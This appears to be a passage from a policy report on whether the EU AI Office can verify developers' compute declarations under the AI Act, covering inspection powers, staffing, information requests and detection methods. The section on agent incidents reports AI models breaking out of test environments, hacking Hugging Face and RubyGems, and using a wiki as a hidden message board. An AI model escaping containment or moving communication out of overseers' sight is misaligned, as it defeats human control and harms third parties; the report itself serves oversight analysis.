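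The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court extends the limit. Failure to notify is arguably a continuing breach, so the five years would not start until the developer notifies.

In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the rules. This power gives the Commission considerable leverage over a company about to launch a product, but no new way to examine how the company trained the model.

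### No right to inspect a data centre

Nothing in Articles 88 to 94, Article 101 or the implementing regulation lets officials enter a data centre, seal a server room, copy records on site or require staff there to answer questions. A provider may invite them in, which may be easier than answering a long series of written requests, but it can refuse a visit without breaching any of these provisions.

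Article 92 gives the AI Office access to a model through APIs and other "technical means and tools", which doesn't appear to include a right to enter a data centre. The best argument for a right of entry relies on employee-level access, since some of a provider's employees can presumably walk into its data centre. But an implementing regulation can't extend the powers in the law it implements, and EU courts require a clear legal basis before officials enter business premises against the owner's wishes. When lawmakers wanted the AI Office to have a right of entry for AI systems, they wrote it out in detail.

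The AI Office also cannot demand information from the cloud company or the chip supplier, because a request under Article 91 goes to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". If a start-up trains a model on rented chips, the Office can ask the start-up for its invoices but cannot compel the cloud company to produce its own records of the rental. Some cloud companies are also model providers, and the Office can question them about their own models but not about a customer's training run.

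The Commission has much stronger powers under two other EU laws. In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 lets it carry out unannounced inspections (dawn raids) and, with a judge's authorisation, search a manager's home. The Digital Services Act gives it similar powers to inspect the business premises of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table's column on AI systems covers those that the AI Office supervises under the 2026 amendments.

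| Power | AI models | AI systems | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy records there | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seal premises or records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information from suppliers | No | Not clearly | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
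| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |

The maximum fine for false information is three times as high for a large model provider as for a company in a competition case, but the Commission has fewer ways to detect false information from a model provider. In a competition case, it can compare a company's answer with documents from the company's offices and suppliers. For AI models, it must rely mainly on material from the provider, unless somebody else volunteers evidence.

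The Digital Services Act would be the more useful precedent for compute. Under it, the Commission can demand information from any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. It can also inspect the business's premises, where it can require access to IT systems and explanations of how they work. A similar power over model providers would let officials examine a cluster's activity logs where the company keeps them and compare them with the cloud company's bills. The Commission's Euratom inspectors have even wider access because they don't need to suspect a breach.

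The Commission can't use these powers just to check a training run. An inspection under either law must concern a suspected breach of that law, and competition law restricts how officials may use the information they collect. According to a recital to the 2026 amendments, information from enforcing the Digital Services Act may be used to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

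### AI systems built on a provider's own model

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and the system that people use. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with an interface, filters and other software. If one company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, the AI Office alone supervises the system. It also supervises systems that are part of platforms or search engines designated as very large under the Digital Services Act.

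The European Commission's *Article 75* page lists systems that national authorities continue to supervise even when a company builds them on its own model. These are systems in medical devices and certain other regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as some systems provided by the police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also generally supervise systems that one company builds on an unrelated company's model.

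The new Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter an operator's business premises, land or property in the EU. They may examine and copy records in any medium, question staff, record the answers, and seal premises or records during the inspection. If the operator obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

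Where national law requires a court's permission to enter, the Office must apply for it. The court checks that any coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but it may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the Office's decision.

Article 75a also lets the Office order a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary. The provisions on models give it no such power. A model provider must maintain its official documentation, but it may have deleted the detailed records of a training run before anyone asks for them.

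The Office could not properly inspect a chatbot as a pretext for searching for training logs of the model behind it, because the inspection must serve the Office's tasks in supervising AI systems and officials must tell the company its subject and purpose. If officials came across such logs while investigating the chatbot, they could probably use them, because Article 75a limits use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which includes the rules on models. The company would probably challenge that use in court.

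The inspection power also covers only premises in the EU that belong to the company under investigation. It therefore excludes a training cluster in Texas, and it may not cover a European data centre where the company only rents chips. The most useful inspection might be of an ordinary office whose computers hold the records of a training run that took place elsewhere.

The Commission has drafted a second implementing regulation for proceedings about AI systems. Under the amended Act, it covers access to the case file and limitation periods, so it could not extend the right of inspection. In November, Uuk and Andrš broadly supported the draft in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection could also matter for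 compute, since an employee or supplier might be the only outside source on a training run.

### Confirming a reported FLOP figure

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, in the 90-day run on 4,000 chips from the earlier sections. It reports that it trained on 14 trillion tokens with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore had nothing to notify.

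The Office could start with an Article 91 request for the documentation, the inputs to the estimate and the invoices for the chips. Genuine invoices would show 8.64 million hours of chip time. At peak speed, the chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the developer's figure implies a utilisation of 27 per cent. The true utilisation is about 39 per cent. Both are within the usual range for language models, so the Office could not detect the false figure from the invoices alone.

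If the answers were insufficient, the Office could ask for the weights and source code under Article 92. The weights would confirm the 100 billion parameters, but not the number of training tokens. Testing the model would not establish that number either, because estimates from test scores are too rough to distinguish two token counts that differ by a factor of only 1.4.

The records most likely to reveal the missing 6 trillion tokens are the training logs, which typically track progress step by step, and the copies of the model that developers save during a run. The Office can request these as information necessary to assess compliance. It could also try to use employee-level access to search the developer's systems directly instead of relying on files the developer selected. It is unclear whether training logs count as part of "the model" for the purpose of such access, and the Commission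 would have to argue that they do if the developer objected.

If the AI Office knew about a run in advance, it might ask for utilisation data while the chips were working, which would make the data harder to alter later. The implementing regulation lets the Commission decide how, and for how long, a provider shares information in real time or close to it. But this rule concerns the method of transmission and does not itself oblige a provider to share live data, so the Office would need to base such a request on Article 91.

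With these powers, the Office could repeat the developer's calculation and check its records for contradictions. An honest developer with good logs could show the Office that its figure was within the 30 per cent margin. To hide a false figure, a developer would have to make its invoices, logs and saved copies of the model agree, and would risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover if it failed.

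The Office still could not compel anyone else to corroborate the figure. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company might have its own records of how heavily they were used, but it could decline to share them. If the developer owned the cluster, there might be no outside record of that use.

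## Does the AI Office have the staff and practice to check what it is told?

The AI Office has a few dozen people to evaluate advanced models. In its first four months with enforcement powers, it asked companies about security, safety practices and copyright, but it does not appear to have checked any compute figures. Outsiders have seen only summaries of its requests, so it may have asked about compute without this being reported.

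### Staff, contractors and advisers

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A late September New York Times article, which Uuk summarises, put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people. The two figures probably describe the same unit. The Times also found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

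The Office as a whole is larger. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, but many of them do other work, such as funding research and helping European companies adopt AI.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they are supposed to check. Epoch AI lists 33 models above the threshold, from 12 developers, so the unit has three people per developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking one compute estimate from the developer's records takes two people six weeks. Checking all 33 models would then take 396 person-weeks. If each of the 36 staff works 44 weeks a year, the unit has 1,584 person-weeks, so the checks would take a quarter of its time in the first year and less after that, when only new models would need checking. The unit could manage this, but it would have less time to test whether models can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

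The Commission can also pay for outside help. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance with AI safety, divided mostly by type of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Such contractors test what a model can do, which is different from auditing the records of a training run.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has met only a few times. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first time the members met in person (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The role covers testing and evaluating models, along with innovation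 and AI adoption.

National authorities are unlikely to make up for a shortage of staff in Brussels, because they do not supervise models and many were slow to set up their own part of the system. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025 (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai).

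### The scale of Euratom inspection

The Commission's Euratom inspectors carry out roughly a thousand inspections a year, though this is an order-of-magnitude figure, not the latest official count. The AI Office has no comparable figure because it has no right to inspect a model provider's premises.

Even with exact numbers for both, a comparison between the AI Office and Euratom would be rough. Euratom inspectors must cover all kinds of civil nuclear installations, including small holders of material, and each installation has a yearly stocktake. The AI Office deals with perhaps one or two dozen companies that have systemic-risk models. A Euratom inspection may be a short visit to check that seals are intact, while a thorough evaluation of an AI model could take several specialists weeks. So ten evaluations a year might be a respectable number for the AI Office, even though ten inspections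 would be far too few for Euratom.

A Euratom inspector's main job is to check declared quantities against records and physical stock, while the AI Office's evaluators mainly study what models can do and how companies control them. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether any of these evaluators works on compute estimates. Doubling the unit's staff would not by itself shift its work towards checking declared figures.

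### Three ways to report a company

The Office has set up three channels for outsiders. Any person or company can use the complaint tool, but only about providers of AI systems that the Office supervises, so it does not cover suspicions about how a company trained a model. Companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel, but it does not cover the duty to notify.

The third channel is the whistleblower tool. According to the European Commission, people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can use it to report possible violations of the Act securely, and the Office keeps their reports confidential. It is the only one of the three channels that clearly covers a missing notification, because it accepts reports about any article of the Act, including Article 52. The phrase "working with" might cover an engineer at a cloud company that rented chips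 to the developer, as well as the developer's own staff. The Office can't compel the cloud company to hand over its records, so a voluntary report from that engineer could be valuable.

### The first requests for information

Between August and December 2026, the Commission's known steps towards the developers of advanced models were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Subject | Closest link to compute |
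|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Requests to some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluators, monitoring after release | Protection of the sites that hold the models |
| Late August | Requests to more than 30 companies | Copyright and training data | Approximate size of the training data |
| September | Confirmation that OpenAI had sent an incident report | Agents' use of an Austrian wiki | None reported |
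| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Break-ins by their agents | None reported |
| November | Further questions to both | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practice | None reported |
| December or January | Formal investigations, reported as planned | Possible failures to assess risk | None reported |

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In competition cases, the Commission uses that name for the milder of its two forms of request. A company can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined, but it must not give a false answer. The procedure for AI seems similar. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a new request to a company that does not respond, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

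Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, while others had not because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

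The questions about safety covered computer security and the physical protection of infrastructure. Virkkunen said the main point was how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A company that fully answers a question about physical protection might name the data centres where it keeps its models. This would be new to the Commission, because a notification need not include any location. But a company can train a model in one place and store it in another, and a list of guarded buildings would not show how long the chips in them worked on a particular training run.

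The second set of requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. These requests are more relevant to compute, since the number of training tokens is one of the two inputs to the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. But in the Commission's template for the summary, companies report the amount of text only in broad bands, and the highest band is everything above 10 trillion tokens. In the false report from the previous section, the developer declared 14 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. Both are in the top band, so an accurate summary would not contradict the false figure.

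Mätzler describes something closer to a question about compute. The requests made clear that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A company that had to document this check would need to provide its compute estimate. If the company was just below 10^25 FLOP and had sent no notification, the Office might be seeing the figure for the first time. The Office would still need to verify it, since it would be the company's own estimate.

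### The response to the agent incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 reports.

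Benifei's complaint may be incomplete. Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post. Either way, the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

A second case raised a similar question about timing. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew of the matter weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On 11 September, independent researchers published details of a May attack by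 OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Regnier said the same day that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The testing gave the EU some evidence independent of the companies' own reports, though the companies had to provide the access.

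In October, the Commission formally demanded answers about the break-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report of 9 October by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Anthropic was included because one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report, says that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. In a speech in October, Virkkunen said that the Office's requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

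In November, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It may also have to defend its right to investigate, because the Act excludes much pre-release research and testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents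 could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

None of these steps required the Commission to verify a compute figure, and it had little reason to do so. Nobody seriously doubts that the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are above 10^25 FLOP, and a more exact total would not change the companies' duties. An incident investigation would examine compute only if the company had failed to notify the Commission of the model involved. As long as incidents determine what the Office investigates, it will learn much about containment and security but get hardly any practice in checking compute.

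### Cooperation or dependence

The Commission's approach since August has been to talk first, then send requests, and keep its stronger powers in reserve. Mätzler describes its supervision before August as very cooperative. Continuing this way where it works lets a small staff concentrate on companies that have not been in touch, because a company that is already answering questions does not need a formal letter. A cooperative company can also offer things the Office has no power to demand, such as a visit to its data centre.

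The EU also argues that the law is strong enough because it obliges companies to assess and reduce risks themselves, under threat of heavy fines or even bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Digital Journal, 2026). On this view, the Office has to read the companies' work critically and intervene when something looks wrong, but it does not have to repeat every test.

Events since August give this some support. When the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered proved inadequate, the Office sent formal requests and then further questions. But the process was slow. More than four months passed between the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the first reports of planned investigations, longer than the 90-day training run in the earlier examples.

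Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast changes. According to Uuk, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The criticism most relevant to compute came in an open letter to the EU's heads of government in November. The campaign and research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. It gives evaluation results and compute use as examples. The letter also asks the Commission to follow up its requests for information with all its powers, from evaluations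 to fines and removal from the market.

If a company reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the Office or ENISA can test the model and compare the results. The EU has begun to do this with two models, and more staff would let it test more. The Office can't verify a report that training took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by testing the finished model, so it has to ask the company for its logs. The criticism that the Office depends on the companies is therefore stronger for compute than for safety, and hiring more evaluators would help less with compute.

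## Could a false or missing declaration be detected?

The AI Office would probably notice if a company sold one of the world's leading models in Europe without notifying the Commission. It would probably not notice if a developer understated a run's compute by a third, or failed to report a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

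A developer can understate a run's compute or not declare the run at all. If the compute is understated, officials already know which company and model to ask about, but if the run is undeclared, they have to find that out first. Erben and colleagues describe seven methods of checking in their study for the Joint Research Centre, which they meant as an overview and which does not recommend a particular combination.

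### Comparing estimates of the same run

The simplest check is to ask the developer for both the hardware and the architecture estimate and compare them. Erben and colleagues suggest adding a third estimate, based on the energy consumption given in the model's technical documentation.

An official can estimate a training run's compute from the electricity it used. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, or about a kilowatt per chip. The 90-day run on 4,000 chips from the earlier sections would use about 8,640 megawatt-hours. Dividing that by a kilowatt per chip gives 8.64 million hours of chip time, which at 40 per cent utilisation comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The official still has to assume the utilisation, so the electricity figure helps to confirm how many chips ran and for how long, but not how much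 computation they did.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference by a factor of more than 10 as evidence of a breach. If a developer understated one figure by a factor of 3, the gap would justify more questions but prove little. If it adjusted the number of tokens, the running time and the electricity to match, there would be no gap. Erben and colleagues concede that the method can't detect this kind of fraud, because every figure comes from the developer. Detailed logs are harder to invent than totals, but a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes logs for individual chips unwieldy. The researchers suggest that regulators consider accepting averages instead.

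The AI Office can already make this comparison, since it can request all of these figures under Article 91. The comparison works only for runs that the developer has declared or at least documented.

### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For billing and maintenance, these companies record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and on what kind of network. These records can indicate the type of work as well as the amount. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for months is probably training a large model. Software can identify training more precisely from power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only where nobody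 was trying to hide it.

The cloud company can estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed by an assumed utilisation, or by working from the data traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues point out that either method gives only an upper limit for the training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for something else. An upper limit does little to expose an understated declaration, since a figure that is too low never exceeds it. It is more useful for finding undeclared runs. If a customer rented enough chips for 5 × 10^25 FLOP and has never notified the Commission, officials can question that customer.

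A developer can make detection harder by splitting a run between cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) compares this to money launderers breaking up a large payment into small ones. A cloud company can fairly easily detect a run spread over several of its own data centres, but it sees only its own part of a run divided among competitors. But splitting gets harder as runs grow. If cloud companies reported every customer above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could hide a run of 1.2 × 10^25 by using two of them, but would need 12 for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and 120 for one of 1.2 × 10^27. Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult even to identify more than ten companies with enough capacity. Training methods that need less communication between sites could make splitting easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have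 already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Cloud records are also weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, because the records are then not independent.

The AI Office can't demand these records from a cloud company. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily request the data from their cloud companies and submit it as proof of compliance. A dishonest developer wouldn't volunteer, though an honest one might welcome the option.

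A legal duty on cloud companies would be hard to enforce outside Europe. Erben and colleagues say that about 75 per cent of data centres are there, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with countries such as the US. The figure may be a mistake, because it matches the US share of a different total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the US had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China about 15 per cent. That leaves roughly 10 per cent for Europe and everyone else, so probably 90 per cent or more of the relevant computing performance is outside Europe.

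### Identity checks on large customers

EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers. A similar rule could require cloud companies to identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute. Erben and colleagues suggest the records could cover the customer's corporate structure, its real owners, what it wants the compute for and whether it meets particular risk criteria. A 2023 US executive order required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models, but the government rescinded it in January 2025.

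Officials could look for undeclared runs by comparing the list of large cloud customers with the list of notifications. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a warning at the halfway point would come at about 3.5 million.

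Customers can evade the checks by renting through intermediaries or from several companies at once, and a developer that owns its chips never appears on a customer list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates thorough customer checks as an established method of medium effectiveness. It covers American export controls, where the seller checks the buyer before shipping the chips, and notes that such a check can't monitor what happens afterwards.

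The AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to make these checks or to give the Office a list of their large customers.

### Mapping the clusters

A map of large clusters and their owners would show which companies could have trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could start with public information, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers could also disclose large sales.

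They also mention a model for compulsory reporting. The same American order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. That threshold would be much too high for the EU's purposes, because a cluster just below it, with about 100,000 H100 chips, could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

Chips are much easier to trace to an owner than to a location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has located the facilities for only 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

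Satellite images work well for detecting the biggest data centres. Above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

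But a developer can cross the AI Act's threshold with a smaller cluster than that. The 90-day run in the earlier sections needed only 4,000 H100 chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Larger runs are easier to detect, because the same 4,000 chips would take two years to reach 10^26 FLOP and a developer in a hurry would need a cluster big enough to see. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

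The Commission can read company announcements and buy satellite images without any special power. But the AI Act doesn't require owners to declare their clusters, and the AI Office can't demand an explanation from an owner that isn't a model provider. Erben and colleagues consider surveillance without the owner's cooperation intrusive, and would use it only as a last resort for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

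### Working back from a model's performance

As developers increase a language model's size, training data and compute, its prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way. An official can therefore test a finished model and estimate how much compute it would take to produce one that good. This can catch both false and missing declarations, and it requires no technical information from the developer.

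The estimates are rough, though. Epoch's are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be estimated at 9 × 10^24. A larger discrepancy is stronger evidence of a false declaration. If a developer declares 5 × 10^24 and the estimate from test scores is 5 × 10^25, the Office has good reason to ask for the logs. Erben and colleagues suggest using the method for spot checks on models that are supposed to be clearly below the threshold.

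A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests officials are likely to use. Distilled models and reasoning models may score well above what would be expected from their own training, so they can look suspicious even when their developers have done nothing wrong. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach.

The Office can already test any product on sale, and it can ask for deeper access under Article 92 if its earlier requests haven't settled the matter. It also has an advantage over an inspector looking for a secret nuclear plant, because the duty to notify covers only models bound for the European market, so the result of an undeclared run should eventually appear in public. The exception is a model kept in-house, such as a large teacher model used to train a smaller product.

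### Reports from insiders

An employee may know about a run that no outside measurement would reveal. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. They can remain anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Follow-up questions are useful for compute because a whistleblower might at first report only that a run was bigger than the company admitted, and the Office would need to find out which logs to request.

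Insiders can expose both understated and undeclared runs, and EU law clearly allows the Office to use their reports. The law has also protected them from retaliation since 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explains. But this method works only if someone knows the facts and decides to report them. A company can restrict who sees the total compute for a run, and an engineer in California may doubt that a European law would help much in a dispute with an American employer.

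### Logging on the chips themselves

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on and record a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that every fingerprint they found belonged to a declared training run. Inspectors could check this by repeating parts of the run. Together with tracking of chip sales, this could detect both understated and undeclared runs.

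Shavit proves that a developer can't make a hidden run harder to detect by spreading it over so many chips that most never save a snapshot of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 chips, each saves a snapshot at random about once every 100 days, and inspectors examine 100 chips. If the hidden run used 4,000 chips for 90 days, the inspectors have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one snapshot from it. If the developer spreads the same work over 40,000 chips for nine days, each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot from the run, but the sample includes about ten times as many of the run's chips, so the inspectors' chance rises to 97 per cent.

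The calculation assumes that the logging software is secure and that the inspectors know about all the chips, neither of which is true today. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective, but the technology isn't available, and governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world would need to cooperate. The AI Act doesn't let the Office require logging on chips or collect the logs from a data centre.

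### Which hardware checks are ready

Two 2026 studies rate how close various checks are to practical use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates technical readiness. Avellar and Grunewald assess checks that the US could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, so their effectiveness ratings concern where chips are and who uses them more than the size of training runs.

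| Check | Technical readiness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and capacity records | Usable now | New, medium effectiveness |
| Inspection on site | Usable now | Established, high |
| Recognising training from a chip's activity | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Not rated |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Established, medium |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term | New, high |
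| Register of chips | Near-term | Not rated |
| Tamper-proof counting of FLOP on the chip | Needs research | Not rated |
| Cryptographic proof of what a run did | Needs research | Not rated |

The studies seem to disagree about customer checks because they look at different problems. Avellar and Grunewald mostly consider a single seller checking its own customers, which is easy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious because cloud companies would have to coordinate to catch a customer who splits its work between them.

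To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It would help confirm that chips on a European register were still in Europe, but not what they were being used for.

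Even inspection can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, according to Avellar and Grunewald, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. They also argue that an imperfect check can be worthwhile as long as it makes cheating more expensive.

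Checks that count operations on the chip would reveal the most about a training run, but they are the furthest from being ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a dishonest operator might be able to tamper with them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on chips, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

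### A compute balance for one cluster

Suppose the AI Office learns that a developer ran a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips for 180 days, or 15,552,000 seconds. It could draw up a compute balance, much as Euratom compares the uranium a plant should have with the amount it measures. At 40 per cent utilisation:

20,000 × 15,552,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer has declared one run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the period. That leaves about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is more than three times the threshold and enough for an undeclared run.

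But the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Compute from the cluster | Left after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Raising the assumed utilisation from 30 to 50 per cent increases the estimated total by about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the gap the Office is trying to explain. If the developer says its chips averaged 29 per cent, an ordinary figure for language models, the gap disappears. The Commission's 30 per cent margin also means that a declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP could be an acceptable estimate of a run that took 1.17 × 10^26, which would leave a gap of only about 0.6 × 10^25 even at 40 per cent utilisation.

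The balance is much clearer in chip-hours. The cluster had 20,000 × 180 × 24 = 86.4 million chip-hours available. Suppose the records for the declared run show that it occupied 63.2 million, which is what 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes at 40 per cent utilisation. That leaves 23.2 million to explain. The subtraction requires no assumption about utilisation, because an hour that a chip spends on a job counts as one chip-hour whether the chip runs fast or slow.

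Utilisation matters again only when the official estimates how large a run could fit into the remaining hours. The uncertainty makes little difference here, because those hours could hold a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 5.0 × 10^25 at 60 per cent, both above the threshold. An undeclared run that used all those hours would stay below the threshold only if the chips worked at less than about 12 per cent of their peak speed.

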